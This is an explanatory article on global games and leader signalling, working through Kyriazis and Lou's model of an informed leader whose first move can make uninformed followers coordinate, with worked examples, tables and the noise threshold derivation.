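# Leader signalling in global games: when an informed leader can settle what uninformed followers do

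## Coordination under uncertainty and how global games resolve it

Leader signalling in global games is a topic in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It concerns groups whose members gain if they all act together and lose if they act alone. The leader knows whether conditions favour acting, while her followers have only a rough idea. She moves first, and the followers see her move and learn something from it before making their own choices. Kyriazis and Lou (2023) write that bank runs, currency attacks, political change and corporate culture all involve this kind of coordination. *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault*, their 2023 paper, contains the core model and revises their 2022 draft, *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games*.

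What a leader can add depends on how the group would do without her. In the 1990s, economists showed that a group without a leader may miss a large part of the gains available to it, even when its members all want the same thing and each know the conditions almost exactly.

### The payoff from acting

Suppose five teammates each decide, separately and at the same time, whether to switch to new software. Learning it takes each person 10 hours. Someone who switches saves v hours whatever the others do, plus 2 hours for every colleague who also switches, because they can share files and fixes. Someone who stays with the old software neither gains nor loses time. If v is 4, a person who switches alone loses 6 hours, but if all five switch, each gains 2.

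Kyriazis and Lou reduce every payoff of this shape to one short expression. Dividing by the most that colleagues can contribute (here 8 hours) gives

payoff from acting = θ + A − 1, payoff from holding back = 0.

A is the share of the other players who act, from 0 to 1. The state θ, which economists also call the fundamentals, stands for all the conditions that make acting more or less worthwhile. In the software example, θ = 1 + (v − 10)/8, so v = 4 corresponds to θ = 0.25. A player who acts alone gets θ − 1, and one who acts with everybody else gets θ.

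Each player gains more from acting when more others act (a higher A), a property called strategic complementarity. Holding back gives a payoff of zero however many others act, so nobody can free-ride on others' effort. Kyriazis and Lou exclude free-riding on purpose, so selfishness is not the cause of any failure in this game.

### When everyone knows the state

Suppose first that everyone knows θ, and knows that everyone knows it. The usual tool for predicting behaviour is then the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only his own. Morris and Shin (2000), in their survey *Global Games*, separate three cases.

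If θ is above 1, a person is better off acting even alone, so everyone acts. If θ is below 0, a person is worse off acting even when everyone else does, so no one acts. These two ranges are the dominance regions, where one choice is best whatever the others do. For the software team, they correspond to v above 10 hours and v below 2 hours.

When θ is between 0 and 1, the game has two equilibria in which no player randomises. In one everyone acts, and in the other no one does. If all the others act, a player who joins them gets θ, which is more than zero. If none of the others act, a player who acts alone gets θ − 1, which is less than zero. The equilibrium conditions give no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

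*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993) takes seriously the argument that sensible people would pick "all act" because every one of them prefers it, but raises a doubt about it. The stag hunt is Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own. Carlsson and van Damme's example is a bet that wins you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines. You would both be better off if you both accepted, but Carlsson and van Damme think many people would hesitate even if the two could talk beforehand. In the notation used here, the bet has θ = 0.1 because the gap between winning and losing is $100,000 and acting together yields a tenth of that.

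Models with two equilibria also explain events poorly. In the early 1990s speculators forced several European currencies out of the Exchange Rate Mechanism, a system of pegged rates, and the Mexican peso fell soon after. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, note that the European currencies had been vulnerable for at least two years and the peso for perhaps one. A model with a "run" equilibrium and a "calm" equilibrium allows an attack on any day of those periods but does not explain why it came when it did.

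### Small private errors

The way out was to drop the assumption that everyone knows θ exactly. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, studied games in which each player observes the payoffs with a little noise. A global game, in the sense needed here, is a coordination game in which each player sees the state with a small private error. Player i receives a signal

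x_i = θ + σε_i,

where the ε_i are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the errors. Before the signals arrive, every value of θ is equally likely (a "flat prior"), so a player's best estimate of θ is his own signal.

A natural strategy is a cut-off strategy, which means acting only if the signal is above some fixed value. The analysis only needs to eliminate, round after round, the choices that no reasonable belief could justify, without assuming that people use cut-off strategies or correctly guess what others will do. Choices that survive every round are called rationalizable.

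Let σ be 0.1. A player with a signal below 0 expects a negative θ and holds back, whatever he thinks the others will do. A player with a signal above 1 acts, also regardless of what he thinks they will do. These two cases only restate the dominance regions.

Now take a player whose signal is 0.1. He knows that nobody with a signal below 0 will act, so at best everybody with a signal above 0 will. Both his signal and any other player's contain errors, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.1, or about 0.14. This gives a 24% chance that any given player has a signal below 0. He therefore expects at most 76% of the others to act, which makes his expected payoff at most 0.1 + 0.76 − 1 = −0.14. He holds back, even though he thinks acting together would be worthwhile.

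By the same calculation, a player should not act on any signal below 0.148, the point at which acting just breaks even. Once everyone can work that out, nobody expects colleagues with signals below 0.148 to act, so the break-even point rises to 0.245. Further rounds raise it to 0.314, 0.363 and 0.399. The same reasoning also works downward from high signals. Players with signals above 1 are sure to act, which makes holding back a mistake above 0.852, then above 0.755, and so on. The two bounds converge on 0.5, so players act on signals above 0.5 and hold back on signals below it.

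In general, if players with signals below k hold back and all the rest act, a player breaks even at the signal b that solves

b = Φ((k − b)/(√2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The right-hand side is the chance that another player's signal lies below k. Feeding each answer back in as the next k produces the two sequences above, and they can stop only where b equals k. There the equation reads k = Φ(0) = 1/2.

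The bounds meet at 1/2 whatever the size of the errors. With σ at 0.01, the first step up from zero reaches only 0.027, and the bounds need many more rounds to meet. Without errors, every θ between 0 and 1 has two equilibria, but any error, however small, leaves only one rationalizable choice at each signal other than 1/2.

An error too small to matter in itself can have a large effect because it prevents common knowledge. Morris and Shin's currency paper shows this using errors that can never exceed a fixed size. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and every signal is 0.40. Everyone then knows that θ is at least 0.35, and so above 0. Everyone also knows that everyone knows θ is above 0, since two signals can differ by at most 0.10 and a colleague's must be at least 0.30. Each further "everyone knows that" lowers the smallest possible θ by another 0.10. The chain holds for four links and breaks at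 the fifth. Common knowledge requires the chain to continue forever, so it is never common knowledge that joint action would be worthwhile. Carlsson and van Damme's stag hunt paper describes the "remote influence" of the dominance regions. A player at 0.40 worries about a colleague who may be worrying about another colleague, and so on down to someone who would never act.

### Why the cut-off is one half

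A shorter argument gives the same number, and later arguments about leaders rely on it. A player's rank belief is the probability he assigns to another player's signal being lower than his own. Under a flat prior, this probability is always 1/2. A high signal may reflect a high state or an upward error, and a player who knows nothing in advance about θ cannot tell which, so he learns nothing from his signal about how it ranks against the others.

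For a team of any size Carlsson and van Damme prove something stronger: every rank is equally likely. A member of the software team gives probability 1/5 to each of the five possibilities, that zero, one, two, three or four of his colleagues have higher signals than he does. If everyone uses the same cut-off and his signal lies exactly on it, the colleagues with higher signals are the ones who will act. On average that is two out of four. He must be indifferent between acting and holding back, so

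θ + 1/2 − 1 = 0, which gives θ = 1/2.

*Global Games*, a set of lecture slides by the MIT economist Muhamet Yildiz, gives a form of the condition that also covers other priors. At the cut-off, the player's estimate of θ equals his rank belief. In games with strategic complementarity, the most eager and the most cautious rationalizable strategies are both cut-off equilibria. If only one cut-off satisfies the condition, these two strategies coincide and no other strategy is rationalizable.

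Twenty rounds of reasoning about other people's reasoning is a lot to ask of anybody. Carlsson and van Damme concede that their proof assumes far more rationality than Rousseau did, quoting his account of hunters who desert the stag as soon as a hare runs past. Morris and Shin offer a partial answer in their survey. Suppose a player estimates θ from his signal, treats every share of others acting as equally likely, and takes the better choice on that basis. This rule gives the same action as the full elimination at every signal. The assumption about others is false away from the cut-off (a player with a signal of 0.9 should expect nearly everyone to act), but the error there never changes his choice. So the prediction can hold for people who reason quite crudely, provided they treat every share as equally likely.

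The equal-ranks argument also applies to the currency model, where Morris and Shin reverse the meaning of θ, so that a high θ means a strong economy and discourages an attack. The government gives up the peg once the share of speculators selling reaches a critical level. Morris and Shin prove that when errors are small, there is a single threshold for θ below which the peg always falls. They then derive a formula for the threshold in the limit as the errors shrink to zero, assuming that the speculator at the cut-off gives the peg an even chance of falling. Yildiz instead has this speculator treat every share of sellers as equally likely, so if a quarter of the speculators is enough to break the peg, the speculator puts the chance that it falls at three quarters. Yildiz's calculation is right, and it changes where the threshold lies but does not affect the proof that there is only one.

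### Risk dominance

The value 1/2 also follows from an older criterion by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who proposed choosing between equilibria by their riskiness. In a two-player game, their test compares what the players would lose by abandoning each equilibrium. A player who abandons "all act" while the other acts loses θ, and a player who abandons "none act" while the other holds back loses 1 − θ. The equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses is risk dominant, so "all act" is risk dominant when θ² exceeds (1 − θ)², which means when θ is above 1/2. In a symmetric two-player game, the risk-dominant action is also the best reply if the other player is equally likely to choose either action.

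Harsanyi and Selten had assumed the uncertainty behind their criterion, whereas Carlsson and van Damme derived it for all games with two players and two actions. As the noise vanishes, repeatedly removing dominated strategies forces the players into the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which both players prefer, is a different one.

In larger groups, the match between the global game's prediction and risk dominance is partly luck. For the payoff θ + A − 1, the two match at any team size. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure has each player expect the others to act independently with probability θ, so the expected payoff is 2θ − 1, which turns positive at θ = 1/2, as in the global game. The match fails when the benefit is not linear in the number who act. Suppose a stag hunt succeeds only if every hunter joins, and the hare's value is expressed as a fraction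 of a hunter's share of the stag. By Carlsson and van Damme's formulas, ten hunters go for the stag in the global game only if the hare is worth less than 0.10. Under Harsanyi and Selten's criterion, the limit is about 0.18.

The assumption of a flat prior matters little when the errors are small, because a precise signal outweighs almost any smooth prior, and Morris and Shin prove a version of the result for general priors. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extend it to any number of players and actions. In these games a single outcome still survives as the noise vanishes, but which one can depend on the exact distribution of the noise. Public information is a more serious problem for the result, because it can bring back several equilibria if it is precise enough, as Morris and Shin (2007) acknowledge in *Common Belief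 Foundations of Global Games*.

The effect of uncertainty also depends on what players are uncertain about. Carlsson and van Damme consider hunters who know the general conditions perfectly but who each, with a small independent probability, come across a hare too good to pass up. If there are five hunters, the probability is 1%, and the stag again requires all of them, hunting the stag remains an equilibrium as long as the safe alternative is worth less than about 0.96 of a share, which is the chance that none of the other four is distracted. If the hunters instead observed a common state with private errors, the limit would be 0.20. Cooperation can survive a fair amount of doubt about individual players, but everyone's uncertainty about how the others read the same situation undermines it. That uncertainty is the more plausible kind for a currency, a bank or a new technology.

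### What the group loses

Joint action benefits the group whenever θ is above 0, but with small errors the group acts only when θ is above 1/2. It therefore misses the gains from acting when θ is between 0 and 1/2, which is half of the range in which the players have a coordination problem. The figures for the software team follow, with payoffs on the scale of θ (one unit is 8 hours).

| Hours saved without colleagues (v) | θ | Payoff if alone | Payoff if half the others act | Payoff if all act | Best for the team | What the team does |
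|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −1.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | Hold back | Holds back |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | Act | Holds back |
| 8 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Act | Acts |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | Act | Acts |

The team should switch once v exceeds 2 hours but waits until it exceeds 6. Just below 6, waiting loses each member almost 4 hours. At v = 4, all five may be nearly certain that switching together would help, yet each stays put because he can count on at most half of his colleagues to switch, which is too few.

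When signal errors are larger, players no longer all make the same choice. In a large group, the share who act at state θ is 1 − Φ((1/2 − θ)/σ). With σ = 0.1 and θ = 0.4, about 16% act, and each loses 0.44. At θ = 0.6, about 84% act and the rest miss out on the gain. As σ shrinks towards zero, this split disappears, but the cut-off stays at 1/2. More accurate private information therefore won't lead a group to act when the state is 0.3.

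Morris and Shin treat this outcome as a benchmark for players with nothing else to guide them, and note that repeated play or other institutions will often let players do better. A leader may be one of the simplest such institutions. She cannot command or pay anyone, and she wants exactly what her followers want, but she knows θ, and they all see what she does before they choose. Kyriazis and Lou ask when that is enough to recover the efficient outcome for θ between 0 and 1/2.

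## What a leader's move tells her followers

### Leading by example

A leader often has no power to give orders. *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (Hermalin, 1998) distinguishes leadership from authority on the ground that people choose whether to follow a leader. They may follow her because she knows more than they do about a project's worth. But if she gains from their effort even when the project is poor, she will be tempted to recommend every project, and sensible followers will discount what she says.

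Hermalin proposes that the leader can lead by example. She works first, where the others can see her, and works harder when the return is high. Because hard work is a burden to her, it can convince followers when talk would not. *Leadership in Teams*, an experimental paper, also tests Hermalin's second device, leading by sacrifice, in which the leader gives up part of her payoff. Komai (2007), in *Leading the Ignorant*, points out that followers in Hermalin's model end up knowing everything the leader knows. The group does better than it would if everyone had known from the start, but only because the leader works harder.

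*Leadership and Information* (Komai, Stegeman and Hermalin, 2007) describes a leader whose followers work harder because she reveals only part of what she knows. Suppose each of five people can put 10 hours into a shared project, and each contribution saves all five r hours. A person gains from her own contribution only if r is above 10. If all five contribute, each gains 5r − 10 hours, which is positive when r is above 2. When r is 5 and everyone knows it, nobody contributes, although each would gain 15 hours if all did.

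Now suppose that only the leader knows r, and the followers think every value from 0 to 19 is equally likely. If she contributes whenever r is above 2, a follower who sees her contribute expects r to be 10.5 on average, which is high enough for him to contribute too. The group then carries out every worthwhile project, including those on which well-informed followers would have shirked.

A leader's contribution does not always persuade her followers. Komai and Stegeman (2010), in *Leadership based on asymmetric information*, show that followers ignore a leader who does not meet a credibility condition, and that large organisations are more likely to have this problem. The example suggests why. With 20 members, joint effort is worthwhile at any r above 0.5, so a follower who sees the leader contribute raises his estimate only to 9.75, less than the 10 hours he would have to put in. They also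 find that a leader with high costs of her own can restore credibility. In the example, such a leader would contribute only to better projects.

All of this work involves free riding. Kyriazis and Lou remove it and ask what an informed leader can do about the remaining obstacle, each follower's doubt about the other followers.

### The game and its assumptions

The game has one leader and n followers, where n is at least 2. Everyone has the same payoffs as in the game without a leader, θ + A − 1 for acting and 0 for holding back. Each player who acts therefore adds 1/n to every other player's payoff from acting. If one member of the five-person software team becomes its leader, n is 4.

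The leader learns θ exactly and chooses first. Each follower then sees her choice and a private signal

x_j = θ + σ_F ε_j,

where σ_F, the follower noise, sets the size of the errors. The errors are normal and the prior is flat, as before, and the followers choose at the same time as one another.

The leader's action counts no more than anyone else's, and she cannot talk to the followers. But they all see her act and know that the others see it too, so each can count on having one ally if he joins her.

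Her choice is also final, because Kyriazis and Lou rule out both exit and delay. This makes her as credible as possible. If she could withdraw after acting, she would risk little, and the followers would learn little from her move. If she could hold back now and join later, they could not tell whether she had seen a bad state or was waiting for them to move.

The leader knows θ, and this is common knowledge, so a follower can take her move as proof that θ lies in a certain range. If she observed θ with some error, her move could only change the probabilities that followers assign to different values of θ.

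Finally, the leader's goals match her followers' exactly, so unlike Hermalin's leader, she has no reason to mislead them. Because the model also excludes free riding, any failure must come from what people know. The assumption of normal errors matters less, since Kyriazis and Lou extend the results to other symmetric distributions, including the logistic.

### How beliefs change when she acts

Suppose the leader acts only if θ is above some cut-off z. Before she moves, a follower with signal x thinks θ is normally distributed around x with standard deviation σ_F. If she acts, he learns that θ is above z. He discards every lower value and scales up the rest so that the probabilities again sum to 1. This gives a truncated normal distribution, whose density is

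φ((θ − x)/σ_F) / [σ_F Φ((x − z)/σ_F)] for θ > z, and 0 for θ ≤ z.

Here φ is the standard normal density. The factor Φ((x − z)/σ_F) is the probability he had given to θ being above z. The mean of the new distribution is

E[θ | x, she acts] = x + σ_F λ((x − z)/σ_F), where λ = φ/Φ.

The second term is the signalling effect, which is how much a follower's estimate of θ rises when he sees the leader act. If she doesn't act, he rules out values of θ above z instead, and his estimate falls to x − σ_F λ((z − x)/σ_F). The table gives some values for σ_F = 0.1 and a leader who acts whenever θ is above 0.

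| Signal (his estimate before she moves) | Chance he first gives to θ > 0 | Estimate if she acts | Estimate if she holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.1% | 0.028 | −0.300 |
| −0.1 | 16% | 0.053 | −0.129 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.080 | −0.080 |
| 0.1 | 84% | 0.129 | −0.053 |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 0.300 | −0.028 |

When the leader acts, the follower with a signal of 0.3 hardly changes his estimate, because he already thought θ was positive. The follower with a signal of −0.3 had been almost certain that joint action would be a mistake, and now knows that it would be worthwhile. Every follower's new estimate is above z, however low his signal.

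A follower learns something from the leader's move even if he does not know her cut-off. The most she can get from acting is θ, which she receives if everyone joins her, so she never acts when θ is 0 or less. Once she acts, it is common knowledge that everyone would gain if all acted. Private signals alone could never establish this, because a follower reasoning about what his colleagues believe about one another would always reach someone whose signal was so low that he would never act. After the leader has acted, no signal is low enough to make joining her a mistake whatever the others do.

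A follower also revises his beliefs about the other followers. Without a leader, his rank belief is always 1/2. To see how it changes, let u = Φ((x − θ)/σ_F), the chance that another follower's signal is below x when the state is θ. Before the leader moves, he considers every value of u from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the average is 1/2. When he learns that θ is above z, he also learns that u is below Φ((x − z)/σ_F). All the values below that limit remain equally likely, so the average is now half of the limit:

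conditional rank belief = ½ Φ((x − z)/σ_F).

A follower whose signal equals z expects 1/4 of the other followers to have lower signals, and one whose signal is one standard deviation below z expects about 8% to. Both reason that their own signals were probably unlucky draws and that most of their colleagues have seen better ones. A follower whose signal is far above z expects close to the usual 1/2.

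### The efficient equilibrium

The game has an equilibrium in which the leader acts whenever θ is above 0 and every follower copies her, whatever his signal.

To check it, consider a follower who expects all the others to copy the leader. If she acts, he knows that θ is positive, and his payoff from joining is θ, so he joins. If she holds back, he knows that θ is at most 0. He would then lose at least 1/n by acting, even if every other follower acted, so he holds back too. The leader also expects everyone to copy her, so her payoff from acting is θ, and she acts exactly when θ is positive.

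This is the efficient outcome because the group now acts whenever joint action benefits its members, not only when θ is above 1/2. In the software team at θ = 0.25, all five used to stay put. Now the leader switches, the rest follow, and each gains 2 hours.

*The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* compares this equilibrium to herding, where people ignore their own information and copy whoever went before. A herd can make the wrong choice if the first mover was mistaken. In this equilibrium the leader knows the state, so a follower does no worse by ignoring his own signal.

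### Why hesitation undoes itself

Kyriazis and Lou give a short proof that there is no second equilibrium in cut-off strategies in which the leader hesitates because she fears that too few will follow, and the followers hold back for much the same reason.

Suppose the leader acts when θ is above z, and followers then join her if their signals are above k. Let y = (k − z)/σ_F be the gap between the two cut-offs in units of noise.

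At θ = z the leader must be indifferent. Each follower's signal is below k with probability Φ(y), so she expects a share 1 − Φ(y) to join. Her payoff is z + [1 − Φ(y)] − 1, which is zero only if

z = Φ(y).

A follower with a signal of exactly k must also be indifferent. He would get θ if everyone joined. The leader has already acted, but each of the other n − 1 followers holds back if his signal is below k, and by the rank belief above the probability of that is ½Φ(y). The loss he expects from this, the miscoordination effect, is therefore (n − 1)/n times ½Φ(y). He is indifferent only if

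E[θ | k, she acts] = ((n − 1)/2n) Φ(y).

He knows that she acts only above z, so the left-hand side is above z, which equals Φ(y). The right-hand side is less than half of Φ(y), so the two conditions contradict each other.

In the remaining cases, k is not finite. If no follower ever joined, the leader would act only when θ was above 1. Any follower who saw her act would then know that he would gain by joining even if no other follower did, so he would join, which rules this case out. If every follower always joins, the leader's cut-off is 0, and this is the efficient equilibrium.

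An example shows the problem with hesitation. Suppose n is 4, σ_F is 0.1, and followers join only if their signals are above 0.4. The leader's best cut-off is then about 0.42. A follower with a signal of 0.4 who sees her act raises his estimate of θ to 0.493. He expects to lose 0.158 because some colleagues hold back, so joining is worth 0.335 to him, and he is far from indifferent. Even a follower with a signal far below zero would expect to gain more than 0.105. Because the leader waits for a better state, her move is convincing enough that all the followers want to join, so she had no reason to wait.

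Kyriazis and Lou warn that equilibria in more complicated strategies without cut-offs might still exist. A direct comparison of payoffs rules these out too. The leader is willing to act only if θ plus the share of followers she expects to join is at least 1. A follower deciding whether to join her faces the same θ and the same other followers, but he has already seen her act, whereas she could not be sure he would join. If she put the chance of his joining at p, his payoff from joining is higher than hers from acting by (1 − p)/n, which is positive unless she was certain of him. This is true in every state in which she acts, so he joins whatever his signal, without needing to know the state. Since every follower reasons this way, she acts whenever θ is positive. The efficient equilibrium is therefore the only one at any level of follower noise above zero.

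The comparison depends on shared payoffs. In the free-riding example, a leader in a group of 20 gains from acting at r = 1 because the 19 followers copy her, but each follower would do better by being the only one to stay out. That is why Komai and Stegeman need a credibility condition and Kyriazis and Lou do not.

### When followers know the state too

If the followers also knew θ exactly, they would learn nothing about it from the leader's move, and the efficient outcome would no longer be the only possible one.

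Suppose the leader has acted. If only one follower joins her, that follower gets θ + 1/n − 1, which is negative when θ is below (n − 1)/n. In that range, it is an equilibrium for no follower to join. It is also an equilibrium for all of them to join, as long as θ is above 0. A leader who expects nobody to follow holds back, because acting would give her θ − 1. So for θ between 0 and (n − 1)/n, the whole group may act, or the leader may hold back because she correctly expects that nobody would join her. Above (n − 1)/n, each follower joins whatever the others do, so the leader can safely act.

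Kyriazis and Lou give the range with several equilibria as 0 to 1/n, in both the paper and the earlier draft. That is correct for two followers, the case they use as an illustration, but too narrow for three or more. 1/n is instead the point above which the followers could gain by acting together even if the leader held back.

For the software team the range is 0 to 0.75, or 2 to 8 hours saved without help from colleagues. Suppose everyone knows that switching saves 6 hours without that help. If the leader switches and nobody follows, she loses 4 hours overall. A colleague who joined her alone would lose 2, so he has reason not to switch if he expects the others not to. Without a leader the range was 0 to 1, so having one ally removes only a quarter of it.

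Some ignorance among followers therefore helps in this game, as it does in Komai and colleagues' model. In their model it keeps followers from shirking on projects of middling value, while in this game it lets the leader's move change followers' minds. A follower who knows that θ is 0.5 can see the leader act and still expect nobody else to join, but a follower with only a rough idea of θ has to work out what the leader must have seen.

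Any amount of noise is enough for the argument, but when the noise is very small, followers must believe that their signals were wildly wrong. With the same four followers, who join only above 0.4, and σ_F reduced to 0.01, the leader's best cut-off is just above 0.40. The argument then requires a follower with a signal of 0.30 who sees her act to conclude that his signal was off by more than ten standard deviations. He might more reasonably conclude that he was wrong about her cut-off, that θ is about 0.30, and that she is counting on support that will not come. If he joins her and the other followers hold back, he would lose about 0.45.

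He cannot have this doubt in equilibrium, where everyone is assumed to guess everyone else's strategy correctly. Kyriazis and Lou therefore also study rationalizable play, which does not need that assumption. Under rationalizable play, the leader is sure to succeed only if σ_F is large enough.

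## How noisy followers' information must be for the leader to decide the outcome

Members of a new team, or strangers in a crowd, may have no basis for predicting one another's strategies. They can still reason from how the payoffs work, how the signals arise, and the fact that the others are reasoning about the same things. But if the followers know the state too well, this reasoning does not rule out the leader and followers holding back when acting together would benefit them all.

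### Removing the choices that no belief supports

Kyriazis and Lou use Δ-rationalizability to find out what reasoning alone can settle. Battigalli and Siniscalchi developed this procedure in *Rationalization and Incomplete Information* (2003) for games in which players have private information and may see one another's moves. It works like the round-by-round elimination in the leaderless game, but also accounts for what players conclude from the moves they have seen.

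The procedure starts with every possible plan for every player. A follower's plan specifies what he will do if the leader acts and what he will do if she holds back. In each round, a plan survives for a player with a given signal only if it is his best choice under some belief that gives no weight to plans removed in earlier rounds and satisfies a set of restrictions, called Δ. In the leader's game, the restrictions cover only the signals. Everyone must believe that the errors are normal, that the prior is flat and that the leader sees θ. Players may believe anything about one another's behaviour that has not yet been ruled out.

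Battigalli and Siniscalchi also specify that a player who sees a surprising move credits the other player with the most sophisticated reasoning that could have produced it. A follower who sees the leader act therefore never treats it as a mistake, and rules out every state in which acting could not have made sense to her.

One of their examples shows how far such inferences can go. An author can work alone or, at a small cost, propose a joint project to a second author. The two would share equally the sum of their abilities plus a small bonus. The most able possible author never proposes, because even with an equally able partner he would gain only half the bonus, which is less than the cost. The most able possible partner therefore infers that anyone who proposes is less able, and refuses. The next most able author then cannot get a better partner, so he does not propose either. The same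 reasoning applies at each lower level of ability, so no joint work takes place. Cooperation fails in this example because a proposal is bad news about the proposer's ability. Similar inferences can help the group in the leader's game, where her move is good news about the state.

Kyriazis and Lou report that two other standard definitions of rationalizability would give the same results in their model.

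### The rounds

Suppose there are two followers and σ_F is 0.1. In the first round, the leader's choice is settled only in the dominance regions. She does not act when θ is 0 or less, and she acts when θ is above 1. Between these bounds, either choice may be right, depending on what she expects her followers to do.

Now take a follower who has seen her act. He knows that θ is positive and that he has one ally, who contributes 1/2 to his payoff. If the other follower holds back, he gets θ − 1/2 from joining, so he should join whatever the other does once his estimate of θ exceeds 1/2. That is true for every signal above 0.50. For any number of followers, the first bound is the signal x at which

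x + σ_F λ(x/σ_F) = (n − 1)/n,

where the left-hand side is his estimate of θ after he has seen her act, and the right-hand side is what he would lose if no other follower joined.

Low signals have no corresponding bound, because every follower can infer from the leader's move that he would gain if all joined. Joining therefore survives at every signal, in this and every later round. After the leader has acted, elimination can only work downwards from the top, whereas in the leaderless game it worked inwards from both ends.

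In the second round, the leader knows that followers with signals above 0.50 will join her. When θ is 0.50, each follower has an even chance of receiving such a signal. She therefore expects at least half of them to join, which gives her an expected payoff of at least 0.50 + 0.50 − 1 = 0. When θ is above 0.50, she is sure to act.

The followers can use the first round in the same way. A follower with a signal of 0.39 thinks there is a 78% chance that the other follower's signal is below 0.50, in which case the other might hold back. The most he can expect to lose from this is half of 0.78, or 0.39, which equals his estimate of θ, so he should join if his signal is any higher. Later rounds repeat these two steps.

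| Round | Leader may hold back for θ up to | Follower may hold back, after she acts, on signals up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Limit | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The leader's bound falls because the followers' bound does, but a fall in her bound does not lower theirs. In every round she may still act at any positive θ, so a follower can always suppose that she does. This is the most pessimistic view he can take of a leader who uses a cut-off, because the lower her cut-off, the weaker the evidence from her move that θ is high.

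For example, suppose a follower has a signal of 0.1 and sees the leader act. If he thinks she acts whenever θ is above 0, he raises his estimate of θ to 0.13 and gives the other follower a 42% chance of having a lower signal than his. If he thinks she acts only when θ is above 0.2, his estimate rises to 0.25 and that chance falls to 8%. The group needs the leader to act in every good state, but her willingness to do so makes her action less convincing.

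### The signalling effect against the miscoordination effect

In the table, the followers' bound stops at about 0.25, so some followers can still justify holding back. With noisier signals, the elimination would have continued until none could. We can tell which will happen by asking whether a follower with signal x would join if he expected the others to join only when their signals are above x. If he would, the elimination cannot stop at x.

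After the leader acts, his conditional rank belief is ½Φ((x − z)/σ_F), where z is her cut-off. In the worst case z is 0, so he expects a share ½Φ(x/σ_F) of the other followers to hold back. They account for (n − 1)/n of the support he could have. He therefore breaks even when

x + σ_F λ(x/σ_F) = ((n − 1)/2n) Φ(x/σ_F).

The left-hand side is the follower's estimate of θ, including the signalling effect of the leader's move. The right-hand side is the miscoordination effect, the loss he expects because other followers may not join. If the equation has solutions, the elimination stops at the largest one, and both choices remain rationalizable for followers with signals up to that point. If it has no solutions, the estimate exceeds the loss at every signal, so the elimination never stops and copying the leader is every follower's only rationalizable choice.

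The next table gives the two sides of the equation for two followers, at two levels of noise.

| Signal x | Estimate of θ, σ_F = 0.1 | Expected loss, σ_F = 0.1 | Estimate of θ, σ_F = 0.2 | Expected loss, σ_F = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.053 | 0.040 | 0.128 | 0.077 |
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.125 | 0.160 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.129 | 0.210 | 0.202 | 0.173 |
| 0.2 | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.258 | 0.210 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.328 | 0.233 |

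With the smaller noise, the loss is larger than the estimate at signals of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The two are equal at about −0.07 and at 0.246, and the elimination, which starts from high signals and works down, stops at 0.246. With the larger noise, the estimate is larger than the loss at every signal, not just those in the table.

Noise matters because it affects a follower's beliefs about his rank among the followers and about θ in different ways. How he thinks he ranks depends only on how many standard deviations his signal lies above zero. A follower one standard deviation above zero gives any other follower a 42% chance of having a lower signal, whether the standard deviation is 0.1 or 0.2. But his estimate of θ doubles when the noise doubles, from 0.129 to 0.258. When a well-informed follower's signal indicates a θ high enough to be worth much, that signal is many standard deviations above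 zero, so he learns almost nothing from the leader's move. A poorly informed follower learns a lot from her move even at quite high signals.

### The threshold

Kyriazis and Lou prove that there is a single level of noise, σ̂_F, above which the equation has no solution and at or below which it has at least one. They plot it against the number of followers but give no formula. One follows from their equation. Write y for x/σ_F, the signal in units of noise. The equation becomes

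σ_F (y + φ(y)/Φ(y)) = ((n − 1)/2n) Φ(y),

which rearranges to

σ_F = ((n − 1)/2n) · Φ(y)² / (yΦ(y) + φ(y)).

A given σ_F allows hesitation if some y satisfies this. The largest σ_F that does so is therefore the largest value the right-hand side can take. The fraction containing y peaks at 0.686, when y is about 0.55, which gives

σ̂_F ≈ 0.343 (n − 1)/n.

| Followers (n) | Threshold σ̂_F |
|---|---|
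| 2 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.31 |
| Very many | 0.34 |

The value for two followers matches the 0.17 in *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games*. The threshold rises with n because the leader contributes only 1/n to a follower's payoff. In a larger group, more of his payoff depends on the other followers, so he has to learn more about θ from her move to outweigh his doubts about them.

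These are large errors. The software team has a leader and four followers, and one unit of θ is worth 8 hours, so the threshold is a standard deviation of about 2 hours. The team has a coordination problem only when switching saves between 2 and 10 hours without help from colleagues, and at the threshold a follower's 95% confidence interval is as wide as that range. A follower who thinks that switching would save about 4 hours would have to allow for anything from 0 to 8. The followers' information must be noisier than this before the leader can count on them to copy her just because they are rational and know that she is too.

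If the errors in the four followers' estimates of the saving instead have a standard deviation of 0.8 hours, each follower can justify not switching when their estimate is 5 hours or less, even after the leader has switched. The leader can justify not switching whenever the true saving is below about 5.2 hours, although the team would gain from switching whenever it is above 2 hours.

### How the leader can fail

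In the earlier example with two followers and σ_F at 0.1, if θ is 0.2, each of the three players would gain 0.2 if everyone acted. The leader knows this, but fears that her followers will join her only if their signals are above 0.246. Each follower would then have a 32% chance of joining, and she would lose 0.48 on average by acting, so she doesn't act and nobody gains anything.

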